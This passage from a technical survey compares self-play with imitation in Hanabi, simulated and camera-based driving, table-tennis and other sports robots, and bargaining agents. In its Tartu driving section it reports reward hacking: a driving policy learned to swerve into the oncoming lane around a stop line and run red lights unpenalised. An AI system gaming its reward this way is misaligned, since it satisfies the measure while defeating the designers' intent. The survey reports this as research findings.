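| Neural self-play agent guided by that program | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The neural agent had almost solved cross-play but did very badly with Will-Hanabi. Its separate training runs had converged on compatible ways of playing, but not the ones people use. Reading the conventions raised the Fable program's score with Will-Hanabi from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi scores with itself.

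For the last row, the researchers trained a neural agent by self-play and penalized it for departing from the program's choices, much as piKL kept Diplomacy agents close to human play. The agent kept nearly all the skill that comes from self-play and also learned to cooperate with Will-Hanabi.

All of these Hanabi partners were programs rather than people. Even without the written conventions, the programs had some human influence, because the models had learned from human text and could already reproduce most of the H-Group rules when prompted.

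## Driving: self-play, imitation and the mixture of both

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest evidence against the general claim that self-play transfers poorly. It describes a driver that trained only with copies of itself, without any recordings of people, and beat the best earlier programs on three leading simulated benchmarks. The result is surprising because drivers, like Hanabi and Overcooked players, have to coordinate with strangers, and a driver trained this way might be expected to do that badly. The Apple team named its simulator Gigaflow, and other researchers use the name for the driver too.

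### Gigaflow's simulated traffic

Gigaflow represents traffic as a list of objects and doesn't produce pictures of streets. Each simulated driver receives the positions, sizes and speeds of up to 20 nearby road users, along with points that mark the lanes and road edges. It doesn't receive their destinations. Up to 150 road users share a map, each with its own destination, and one neural network controls all of them. The roads come from eight artificial maps, which the simulator stretches, skews and mirrors. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors.

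A single network would normally make every driver behave alike. To prevent this, the simulator gives each driver a different size, a different response to the throttle and steering, and different reward weights. Some drivers put avoiding collisions above almost all else, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. Each driver receives its own weights but not those of the others, so it has to cope with behaviour it can't predict. The simulator also makes up to 5% of drivers occasionally overlook other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. These erratic drivers serve much the same purpose as the beginners in Fictitious Co-Play, which prepared Overcooked agents for unfamiliar partners.

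Some skills took a lot of practice. In one test, an obstruction forces several motorway lanes to merge into one. After a billion simulated steps, the cars avoided hitting one another but couldn't merge across several lanes. After 100 billion steps, a tenth of the full run, they all got through reliably.

The team then tested the finished driver on three benchmarks it had not trained on. CARLA is a simulator with long routes and staged hazards. nuPlan and Waymax recreate short scenes from recordings of real traffic.

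| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier program in the comparison |
|---|---:|---:|
| CARLA, testing routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, Val14 scenes | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

All the scores are out of 100, but the benchmarks define good driving differently. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan doesn't penalise it at all. Gigaflow led on both, so it handled some change in the scoring criteria as well as new roads and new partners.

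The earlier CARLA programs were hand-written experts, so the clearest comparison with imitation is on Waymax, where the earlier program was a behavioural clone of human drivers. The clone collided in 4.59% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. The team reviewed all 187 of Gigaflow's collisions there and judged that it had caused, and could have avoided, only five.

A formula, not people, controlled the other cars in both nuPlan and Waymax, though Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that their driver performed well "amidst human drivers". The formula, called the Intelligent Driver Model, sets a car's speed mainly from the gap to the vehicle ahead. The recordings supplied the starting positions and, in Waymax, the paths that the other cars followed. In a separate test, Gigaflow drove an average of 3 million kilometres between incidents, but it shared the road only with cautious copies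 of itself, so the figure isn't comparable with human crash rates.

### How much human knowledge the reward carries

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues use a reward function with nine terms, which they call "minimalistic". It rewards a driver for reaching its destination, keeping to its lane and moving forward at a reasonable speed. It penalizes collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing, crossing a stop line on red and time spent moving.

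Some of these terms supply the very conventions that self-play can't discover alone, such as which side of the road to use. In Gigaflow, the map gives every lane a direction, and the reward at each step includes

α × min(cos θ, 0)

where θ is the angle between the car and the direction of its lane, and α is the driver's own weight for this rule. A car that follows the lane has a cosine of 1, so the term is zero. A car that drives straight against the lane has a cosine of −1 and loses α. The designers made α vary a hundredfold between drivers, but it is always positive, so no driver is ever rewarded for choosing the wrong side.

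Gigaflow's designers also had to stop the drivers from learning to run red lights. Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight. Gigaflow's discount is 0.1% per 0.3-second step, so a 10-second wait lowers the value of all later rewards by about 3%, and a one-minute wait lowers it by about 18%. Running a long red light could therefore bring more reward than waiting. The designers limited red lights to 10 seconds in training and found that the drivers still waited at much longer ones in the benchmarks.

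The reward didn't specify other skills, such as merging in turn, crossing a busy roundabout, waiting for a gap before turning across traffic or making a three-point turn. The drivers learned these from having to share the road. Gigaflow used no human driving data, but its designers wrote in several of the customs that such data would have contained. They could do so because a formula and a map are enough to describe which way a lane runs, though courtesy at a junction is harder to put into a formula.

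### The same approach in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's approach, aiming to eventually put a self-play driver on the streets of Tartu, Estonia. They trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes and used similar randomised rewards. Their two networks were each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The simpler one trained on 630 years of simulated driving, and the other, a transformer, trained on 57 years.

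On CARLA's testing routes, the two networks scored 30 and 29, against Gigaflow's 93. The score rises with the share of each route a car completes and falls with its infractions. The simpler network completed 56% of the distance and the transformer 84%, but the transformer committed more infractions.

The transformer had trouble mostly with traffic rules. It hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did. Both networks sometimes turned the wrong way at junctions or got stuck. In one common deadlock, a car pulled out to pass another, met an oncoming vehicle and stopped, and then neither gave way.

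Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of the transformer's red-light violations and attributed about 84% to a difference in how the training simulator and the CARLA benchmark define a violation. The simulator penalised a car for touching a stop line while the light was red. CARLA penalises a car that hasn't fully entered the junction when the light turns red, even if it has already crossed the line.

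The other 16% were reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what it was meant to measure. The stop line covered only the lane leading into the junction, so the car learned to swing into the oncoming lane, drive round the end of the line and run the red light without a penalty. As far as Sisask and colleagues know, Gigaflow treated red lights in much the same way, yet it hardly ever ran one, and they can't explain why.

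The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers gave no penalty for driving past a stop sign, which led to violations. In 62% of the 117 violations they watched, there was nobody to yield to. In 24% the car yielded but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14% it created a dangerous situation.

The physics had to change too. Cars in early versions took bends at impossible speeds, so the researchers added a limit on tyre grip. They also multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1, which differed from car to car. Without this variation, training never required the cars to correct for unpredictable controls, and in CARLA they steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress.

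To test whether the cars followed priority rules, the researchers set up 63 encounters in which a car behind a stop line on a side road would meet a car on the main road if neither slowed down. The same network drove both cars, and they never collided. But the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters, even though it legally had priority. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one encounter. The copies had learned to avoid each other without using the line, in a way that a human driver who expected priority wouldn't know about. The cars also treated pedestrians inconsistently, stopping for 39% of those waiting at a crossing.

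The experiment differed from Gigaflow in network size, maps, amount of practice and several details of the simulator, so it can't show which of these differences accounts for the gap in scores. It does show that the general recipe of self-play with randomised rewards isn't enough to reproduce Gigaflow's results.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Designers can take customs from people instead of writing more of them into the reward. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call their version "spiced" self-play. They consider reward design laborious and brittle, so they kept their reward as simple as possible. A driver gets 1 point for reaching its destination, loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and gets nothing otherwise. A driver trained only on these rewards may learn to reach its destination in reverse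 or on the wrong side of the road.

The method has two stages. The researchers first trained a behavioural clone on 200 recordings of nine seconds each, or 30 minutes in total, of expert drivers at the wheel of Waymo's cars. They then froze the clone and used it as the anchor policy for self-play, an idea that came from Diplomacy. Self-play started from random parameters and ran for 20 billion steps, equal to about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The cost that training minimised included the penalty

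λ × the average of log(τ(a) / π(a)) over actions a drawn from τ

where τ is the clone, π is the driver and λ was 0.075. Training applied the penalty in the situations that the self-play driver got into, including many that the recordings didn't contain.

This penalty averages over the clone's actions, whereas Diplomacy's piKL averages over the agent's own. Suppose the clone brakes half the time in some situation and the driver brakes with a probability of 0.001. The penalty, before it is multiplied by λ, is about 2.8, compared with about 0.7 under piKL. The penalty is therefore especially large when a spiced driver abandons something that people often do.

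The researchers tested the drivers on 10,000 new scenes in which every other road user repeated its recorded movements. They counted a collision as the driver's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the driver was moving towards it. SMART, the imitation model, learns to predict the movements of road users. The version trained on 52 days of data was then trained further while driving in simulation.

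| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Arrived with no collision or off-road event |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |
| Pure self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
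| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Spiced self-play, which used 30 minutes of human driving, caused a third as many collisions as pure self-play and fewer than half as many as imitation on 52 days of data. Its collisions were also milder, with 2% changing the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with about 23% for pure self-play.

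However, the spiced driver left the road more than twice as often as pure self-play. The two changes nearly cancel out, so the share of trips without a mishap barely moved, from 96.7% to 96.8%. A collision with another road user is often worse than running over a kerb, so the trade may be a good one, but the human data mostly changed the kind of failure. (The imitation model's low figures in the last column come largely from missing the destination, since a car had to get within two metres of it.)

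The spiced driver also took longer per trip, averaging 6.4 seconds against 3.8 for pure self-play. It kept a greater distance from other cars and gave way at junctions.

The clone contributed very little driving skill. On its own it completed only 37% of trips safely, while the self-play driver anchored to it completed 97%. Lerer and Peysakhovich also found in their grid world that most of the skill came from self-play rather than imitation.

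The thirty minutes include only the driving that the clone copied. Self-play also used roads, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, and each destination was a place that a real road user had reached. With only ten such scenes, the spiced driver caused collisions in 14% of tests. These data also come from people, though they are much cheaper than good demonstrations.

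### What a test with replayed traffic can measure

Replayed drivers never react, so they can't brake for the car under test or misread an odd manoeuvre and respond badly to it. The recordings may also favour a car that moves at a human pace, because the other road users left room for the original human driver at particular moments. A car that arrives three seconds early may find the space occupied. Some of the spiced driver's advantage could therefore come from matching the original driver's timing, which would matter less if the other road users could adjust.

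Another experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues gives some reason for caution about this test. They trained drivers directly among replayed traffic, without self-play. These drivers caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of the replayed scenes, fewer than the spiced drivers did, but the rate rose to 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. They had become very good at avoiding cars that never react but had no practice with cars that do.

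The researchers also tested the 200 scenes in which the most paths crossed. The 30-minute spiced driver caused collisions in 2.6% of runs, compared with 4.9% for pure self-play and 2.7% for the imitation model trained on 52 days of data, so its advantage over imitation nearly disappeared on this measure. When the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other cars in these scenes, so that they could at least slow down, the spiced driver caused collisions in 2.8% of runs and pure self-play in 3.8%. With three hours of human data, the spiced driver's rate was 3.6%, so the benefit of the anchor is less certain when the other cars react.

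### Better anchors or better traffic

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a better model of human driving as its anchor. This was CAT-K, a strong imitation model trained on Waymo's recordings. The paper measured realism, a score that is higher when the recorded human movements are more probable under the program's simulated ones. Anchoring raised the score from 0.710 to 0.741, compared with 0.766 for CAT-K itself. The anchored driver was about a fiftieth of CAT-K's size and ran roughly ten times as fast.

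The quality of the anchor made little difference. The driver still reached 0.732 with a much smaller reference model that scored only 0.636 itself. The form of the guidance mattered more. A KL penalty improved on pure self-play, but rewarding the driver for each action that people were likely to take did not. People in the same situation do different things, and a reward for likely actions pushes the driver towards the most common one instead of the whole range.

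The realism score also has faults. Chang and colleagues describe a car that loses points for driving safely straight on because the recorded driver turned into a car park. A program can even score higher by repeating a collision that appears in the recording only because of sensor noise.

Without an anchor, *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) achieved nearly the same realism for vehicles. It uses real maps but no human demonstrations, and its reward follows Gigaflow's. Its roads contain copies of the driver and scripted traffic, including roadworks, crashed cars, jaywalkers and vehicles controlled by several rule-based programs.

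| Method | Vehicle realism | Vehicle collision rate | Pedestrian and cyclist realism |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pure self-play with a simple reward | 0.710 | 0.038 | 0.648 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 0.036 | 0.729 |
| TerraZero | 0.740 | 0.006 | 0.688 |
| CAT-K (imitation) | 0.766 | 0.060 | Not reported |

TerraZero used far more computing power than the first two methods, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of its traffic. The table does show that realistic vehicle movements don't require human demonstrations. Demonstrations still helped with pedestrians and cyclists, whose habits are harder to derive from lanes and traffic lights.

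TerraZero scored 94.19 on nuPlan's Val14 scenes, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. The best purely imitative program in Wu and colleagues' comparison scored 85.37. TerraZero's lead over imitation was wider on InterPlan, which adds unusual hazards to nuPlan scenes. It scored 70.87 there, compared with 63.66 for a rule-based planner and 36.96 for the best imitative program. A reinforcement-learning driver from *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) scored 42.1, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't guarantee a good result.

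Wu and colleagues attribute TerraZero's success to its scripted hazards. InterPlan tests driving around roadworks, accident sites and jaywalkers, and TerraZero had trained with all three. That is a legitimate way to prepare a driver, but it depends on designers anticipating what might go wrong. The researchers also describe the system's left-hand driving as emergent, but, as in Gigaflow, the map specifies each lane's direction and the reward penalises driving against it.

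### Learning to drive from cameras

All of these drivers receive a tidy list of objects, while a real car has to work from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) goes a step closer to real driving by training a camera-based driver through self-play. It compares this driver with a version trained by behavioural cloning, in a scene that starts near the edge of the road. The self-play version slows down and steers back into its lane, while the clone drifts off the road. Self-play drivers often get into such positions during training, but the expert drivers that a clone imitates rarely do. The clone's drift is an example of compounding error, although a single scene can't show how often it happens.

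*TerraTransfer* (2026) combines self-play and imitation without using human demonstrations. It first trains a teacher by self-play in TerraZero's simulator, where the teacher has direct access to the map, and then uses the teacher to train a driver that works from images. This second stage resembles imitation, with the teacher program providing the examples instead of a person.

Such a teacher may not need self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a teacher trained alongside up to ten copies of itself to one trained alone among recorded and rule-based traffic. Across six tests, the best self-play version did about as well as the one trained alone, with no consistent advantage. Some of the success of self-play in driving may therefore come from trial and error in varied traffic, regardless of what controls the other cars.

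### Public roads

The evidence for pure self-play driving comes from simulation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked only in simulation and say their results can't support claims about the physical world until someone transfers such a driver to a real car. Sisask and colleagues consider their collision and off-road rates still too high for real traffic. They also assumed in training that a car can see every object around it, even behind a wall. Cornelisse and colleagues, whose best drivers used human data, also leave open how well their drivers would perform on the road.

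None of the three teams reports a test on public roads, but a company could have tested a pure self-play driver there without publishing the results.

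## Robots in sport: from simulated matches to physical ones

Unlike the simulated self-play drivers, sports robots already compete in the physical world. A real match has the same rules and scoring as a simulated one, so mainly the physics changes, as does the opponent if the robot plays people. Results range from a table tennis robot that beats professionals to a tabletop-game robot that lost nine of ten games to a casual player. The difference seems to depend more on how accurately each team modelled its machine than on how it used self-play.

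### Where simulation and reality differ

Real motors take time to respond to a command, a delay that a simulation can leave out. Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) describe Ace, a robot built by Sony AI, in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*. In a test swing, Ace's racket reached 22 metres per second and was up to 12.8 cm from its commanded position. Dividing the distance by the speed gives a delay of just under 6 milliseconds. A table tennis ball is 4 cm wide, so a policy trained with motors that responded instantly would badly mistime its shots.

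Sensors also add errors. In *Bridging the sim2real gap in the table tennis robot* (Bi, Conti and colleagues, 2026), cameras locate the ball 200 times a second with an error of about 3 mm. The simplest way to estimate the ball's speed is to divide the distance between two consecutive positions by the 5 milliseconds between them. If one position is 3 mm too far forward and the next 3 mm too far back, the estimate is wrong by 1.2 metres per second. Measuring over 20 milliseconds reduces the error to 0.3 metres per second, but the estimate is then slightly out of date.

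Friction, spin and the contact between ball and racket are also hard to model, and some errors stay hidden until play gets faster. In the usual formula, air drag grows with the square of speed, so a wrong drag coefficient produces four times the error in drag when the ball travels twice as fast. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), only after Ace had played increasingly strong people did the team discover that its simulator overestimated drag on very fast shots, so that smashes that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality.

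Bi and colleagues measured how much such errors can hurt performance. They trained a policy in a simulation that used physics formulas to predict the ball's flight. They then tested it on recorded shots by real players, first with those formulas and then with a neural network trained on about 100,000 real ball flights.

| Recorded shots | Returned using formulas | Returned using the network |
|---|---:|---:|
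| 200 rally shots by university players | 80 | 146 |
| 200 rally shots by professionals | 81 | 117 |
| 100 serves | 68 | 76 |

The policy was the same in both columns, so the gain came entirely from better predictions of the ball. Predicting further ahead produced smaller gains, and serves hardly improved. A recorded player can't respond to the robot's returns, so the test measures hitting rather than match play.

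### Measuring, randomising and retraining

One remedy, called system identification, is to measure the real machine and fit the simulator to it. Mukai and colleagues recorded how each of Ace's joints followed its commands and fitted a formula that included a delay of up to 3 milliseconds. They estimated that the resulting model predicted the racket's position to within 0.06 cm on average.

*KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays KLASK, a tabletop game in which each player moves a striker with a magnet under the board and tries to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. A neural network predicts the striker's next velocity from the last ten commands and velocities, so it can learn the motors' delays and limits without a formula for them.

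Another remedy is to randomise the simulator, as the developers of self-play drivers did with steering and acceleration, so that the policy can't rely on one exact set of physics. In *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) varied the weight and friction of a humanoid robot and the bounce and drag of the ball, and added noise and delays to the robot's observations. Their published percentages correspond to 17 successful returns out of 20 on the real robot, compared with 3 of 14 without randomised ball physics and 5 of 15 without noise in the ball observations. The samples are small, but the differences are large.

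In KlaskTron, randomised training failed completely on the real robot when the simulator had idealised motors, whereas the learned motor model worked even without randomisation. These results seem to count against randomisation, but the randomised settings the paper lists are friction, bounce and the ball's mass. None of them makes a motor slow to respond, so the real robot probably lay outside the range of simulators in which the policy had practised. Randomisation is therefore useful when designers know roughly what they are uncertain about.

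A robot can also keep training in the real world, but more slowly. The KLASK simulator runs 20 million steps in about 12 minutes on one graphics card. At the robot's 50 decisions per second, the same practice would take more than four days of continuous play. Bi and colleagues describe earlier table tennis projects that alternated between simulated training and sessions with people, which meant collecting new data each time.

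Sony AI used data from real play to improve the simulator, then retrained the policy there rather than on the robot itself. The retrained robot could compete with stronger players, whose faster shots provided data that the team had lacked. The muscle-driven robot in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) avoided part of the problem because its simulator replayed recorded ball flights until the ball hit the racket.

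### Ace against professionals

Ace became widely known through *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players with an Autonomous Robot*, which Dürr and colleagues published in Nature in April 2026. It is unclear how much of its skill came from self-play. Sony AI's president, Michael Spranger, said in the company's account that "the robot plays against itself to improve". But Bi and colleagues, whose work is part of the same research effort, describe a policy trained "entirely on single shots in simulation". In a single shot, the robot returns one incoming ball and the exercise ends, so no opponent has to reply. Bi and colleagues may be describing a different version, or Spranger may have been speaking loosely.

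Human play contributed more clearly. Sony AI's *Ace Research Project* explains that the simulated training shots started from moments in recorded human games. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that, for the 2026 matches, the team added shots from Ace's earlier matches and from practice against professionals. Ace therefore practised against the kind of shots people hit, even though it learned its own strokes by trial and error.

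The robot's serves came from a separate search for motions that produced high speed and spin. The team tested the best candidates on the robot and removed those that failed. In rallies, the 2026 version sampled among nine skills, one for each combination of three directions and three kinds of spin, to be less predictable. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, says that most of the reinforcement learning went into skill and that tactics and strategy still have room to improve.

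The engineering was just as important. Ace has twelve cameras and sensors, and a custom-built robot with eight joints. It reacts to visual input in about 20 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 for elite players. Mukai and colleagues had found that a commercial industrial robot couldn't always swing fast enough, because air resistance on the racket overloaded its motors and triggered an emergency stop.

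In April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who had over ten years' experience and trained about 20 hours a week. *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* (Walia, 2026) reports that Ace lost both matches against professionals but took a game from one of them. In December 2025, it beat two more elite players and one of two professionals, according to Sony AI (2026). The table shows its sessions against professionals between February and April 2026. Each match was the best of three games.

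| Opponent | Best world ranking | External umpires | Matches won by Ace |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Hirano | Women's 5 | Yes | 100% |
| Kihara | Women's 13 | Yes | 100% |
| Shiomi, first session | Women's 32 | No | 75% |
| Shiomi, second session | Women's 32 | No | 100% |
| Nagao | Women's 195 | No | 100% |
| Ryuzaki | Men's 99 | Yes | 33% |
| Okano | Men's 179 | No | 100% |
| Igarashi | Men's 211 | Yes | 50% |
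| Ono | Men's 296 | No | 0% |

Ace won at least one match against seven of the eight players. Mukai and colleagues report eight of nine, perhaps because they counted Shiomi twice. Ace did much better against the women than against the men. Miu Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist, thought it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men, because men with stronger serves or more power could break through its defence.

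Ace's results show impressive transfer to real physics, but they provide little evidence about how easily opponents could exploit it. The opponents were playing Ace for the first time, and only Shiomi has a second session in the results. KataGo also beat strong players for years before researchers trained a program to find its weakness. Learning alone can't explain Ace's improvement since 2025, because the team also gave it stronger motors, lighter parts, faster ball detection and larger networks.

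### Separating strokes from strategy

Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Hitter to Player*, make it easier to see what self-play contributes. They trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints, to play table tennis. A robot can lose a point because it aimed at the wrong place or because it couldn't hit the ball there. If it learns both skills together, it is hard to tell from a better result which one improved. The researchers therefore used separate policies for aiming and hitting, connected by a single instruction specifying where the ball should land.

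Training had three stages:

1. The robot learned to return individual simulated balls to a given target. A planner based on physics formulas calculated when and where to hit, and a neural network controlled the body.
2. Two simulated robots played rallies. One kept learning while the other used an earlier copy of its policy. The system chose targets without considering the opponent's position, so the learner practised hitting but not strategy.
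3. The researchers froze the hitting policy and trained another policy, again by self-play, to choose among nine landing areas.

To test the second stage, the researchers gave another copy of the first-stage robot the same amount of extra training on individual balls. The robot trained in rallies returned more balls legally and placed them more accurately. Since both robots had the same amount of extra practice, practice alone can't explain the advantage, which probably came from the situations that rallies produced. The experiments with simulated wrestlers trained against opponents had no such comparison.

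With the hitting policy frozen, the learned strategy won 89% of simulated points against a robot that always aimed at the centre, 82% against one that aimed at random, and 73% against one that aimed as far as possible from its opponent. The strategy did more than aim away from the other player, since its choice of target also depended on where it had last aimed.

The real robot beat one recreational player 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9. The researchers didn't test the simpler strategies in real games, so these scores don't measure how much the learned strategy helped. The system also relied on external cameras, ignored spin and always served to the same target. The robot may also have learned partly from human movement, since its training reward included a term from a method that usually encourages robots to move like recorded people.

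Self-play has also worked with football robots. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Haarnoja and colleagues trained small two-legged robots in simulation to get up and to score. They then combined these skills in one policy and improved it through one-on-one games against earlier copies. To prepare the policy for real robots, they randomly varied the simulated physics and pushed the simulated robots during training. The policy then worked on the real robots without further training. With it, they walked 181% faster than with a hand-written controller, turned 302% faster and kicked the ball 34% faster. These figures measure movement and don't show how well the robots would play against people or unfamiliar teams.

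### KLASK and the choice of opponents

Ramachandran and colleagues compared three ways of choosing opponents for simulated KLASK. Training only against the best opponent so far was unstable, which they attribute to a lack of variety. Picking past versions at random and favouring recent ones both worked, and they found the two methods comparable but give no figures. When favouring recent versions, they made each version 0.9 times as likely to be chosen as the next newer one, so a version ten places back was about a third as likely as the newest. AlphaStar's developers had also found that training against past opponents helped prevent an agent from forgetting how to beat them.

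Rewarding the robot only for the outcome led to passive play. The researchers therefore added rewards for moving the ball towards the opponent's goal and for defending, then phased them out.

On the real board, the trained policy switched between attack and defence and made defensive shots off the walls, but it won only one of ten games against a recreational player. It often moved in the right direction but missed the ball by 0.5–1.5 cm. The striker can lag about 0.4 cm behind its magnet when it changes direction, and errors in locating the striker and ball also contribute. A more accurate physics simulation might turn some misses into hits. Nobody tested the same person against the robot in simulation, so we can't tell how many games it lost through physical errors and how many through weak play.

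### Learning to move from amateur tennis players

The closest comparison that relies on imitation is Zhang and colleagues' tennis robot. Full tennis matches are hard to record precisely, so they recorded five amateurs performing separate movements, such as forehands, backhands and side steps. This took five hours in total and required an area of only three by five metres. The recordings showed how people move but not how to choose the right movement for an incoming ball.

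The researchers first trained a policy to reproduce the movements and compressed them into a set of numerical codes. A second policy then learned through reinforcement learning to choose codes that would return the ball. It could adjust the wrist directly, because the recordings weren't accurate enough there. To keep the rest of the body close to human movement, the researchers limited each code to

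μ + λ × σ × tanh(a)

where a is the policy's choice, and μ and σ are the average and spread of the codes that fit the recorded movements in that situation. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the policy can never move more than λ standard deviations from the average. An anchor policy with a KL penalty makes unusual actions costly, whereas this method rules them out.

In simulation, the robot returned 96.5% of forehands to within 2.5 metres of the target. Removing the limit lowered this only to 93.1%, but made the movements much jerkier. Removing the wrist adjustments lowered it to 82.4%. Reinforcement learning without human movements failed to learn the task. This failure depends on the robot, reward and training method, and legged football robots have learned athletic skills without copying people. Still, the recordings evidently made a very difficult search manageable, as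 human games did for AlphaStar.

The real robot sustained rallies with people, but a return only had to land inside the court to count as successful. In training, the robot hit a series of launched balls without an opponent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that competing with professionals might require training with several agents. No study has yet trained the same sports robot with both imitation and self-play, so the results can't show which transfers better to real physics.

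### Outside the court

A court also removes many difficulties a robot would face elsewhere. Sony AI could measure one kind of ball and table in great detail. Bi and colleagues printed dots on the ball to track its spin, and Zhang and colleagues covered theirs in reflective tape. Ace's opponents couldn't cross to its side of the table, so they stayed out of the robot's way.

Ace coped with some events that are hard to simulate, such as balls that clipped the net. But the ball's size, weight and purpose stayed the same. A household robot might have to pick up a soft bag, an overfull cup or an object it has never seen, and its designers couldn't measure each one beforehand. It might also have to decide whether a kitchen is clean enough, and there is no agreed score for that. None of these sports experiments tested a robot in a home, with unfamiliar objects or on a task without a score.

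## Language agents: negotiation and text games

A negotiation over a few objects can be scored exactly, even though the players negotiate in ordinary conversation. Researchers have used such games to test whether language models that practise with copies of themselves can then negotiate with people. More recently, they have tested whether playing games also makes a model better at mathematics.

### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

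In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) studied a game in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls by exchanging typed messages. Each player has private values for the objects, and the whole set is worth 10 points to each player. One player might value the only book at 6, the only hat at 4 and the balls at 0. When one of them signals a deal, both separately record who gets what. Both score zero if the records disagree or if they give up, which they can do after ten turns.

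The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a neural network to reproduce them. This imitation agent wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then used reinforcement learning to train a copy of it to win more points against the original, which they kept frozen. They also tested both agents with planning. Before each message, a planning agent considered ten candidates, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the message with the best average result.

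| Agent | Score against the imitation agent | Score with people | People's score | Deals reached with people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward-trained | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward-trained with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reward training greatly improved scores against the imitation agent, but it lowered the average score with people from 4.7 to 4.3. Lewis and colleagues write that their reward-trained agents outperformed imitation in negotiations with people. Without planning, that is true only of negotiations that ended in a deal, where the reward-trained agent averaged 6.4 and the imitation agent averaged 6.2.

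The agent had learned to repeat the same demand in different words. This worked well on the imitation agent, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The reward-trained agent with planning outscored its human partners, but it earned slightly less than the plain imitation agent because 43% of its negotiations failed.

### Why the language drifts

Lewis and colleagues froze one of the two agents because, when both kept learning, their messages diverged from human language. As a further precaution, they trained on the human dialogues for one update after every four updates on reward.

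Suppose an agent writes "hat hat hat" when it wants three hats. If its partner learns what this means, the pair scores as many points as it would in proper English. The reward depends only on the final division, so it doesn't discourage the new phrase. After many such changes, the two agents share a convention that nobody else understands. Researchers call this language drift. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) likewise explains drift as the speaker and listener adapting to each other and moving away from how people talk.

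Rewarding grammatical sentences isn't enough to prevent drift. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) tested adding a reward for sentences to which a language model assigned high probability. This reduced the drift somewhat, but the words still lost their meanings, so an agent could write "I would like the hat" and mean the balls.

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, a model trained on human language writes several candidate messages, and reward training affects only which one the agent sends. This reduced language drift and, of the methods compared, gave the best results with people. But the agent can't learn to send a useful message that the language model never suggests.

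### The same game with GPT-3.5

Later language models had learned from far more human text before they played any games. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on almost the same bargaining task. In each round the model played 500 games with itself, and the researchers then trained it to reproduce the dialogues that scored above average. They used no human games or anchor policy.

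Over ten rounds, the model's score with itself rose from 0.4 to 5.8, and its score with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9. In a cooperative version, where both players received the sum of their points, its score with people rose from 4.6 to 11.6 out of 19. The model's language remained understandable, perhaps because it had little time to drift in ten rounds. The researchers also suggest that a model trained on text by many people may behave like a varied population of partners. However, the cooperative score with people had begun to fall before the tenth round.

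The model mostly learned to complete the game. At first it often invented objects or made invalid proposals. In the original version of the game, training raised the share of negotiations with people that ended in a deal from 13.3% to 76.5%. Scores in those completed negotiations didn't rise with further training, so the model probably hadn't become a better bargainer. Training on 300 human games worked about as well as self-play, giving a score of 4.8 with people. Two rounds of self-play after that raised the score to 5.7.

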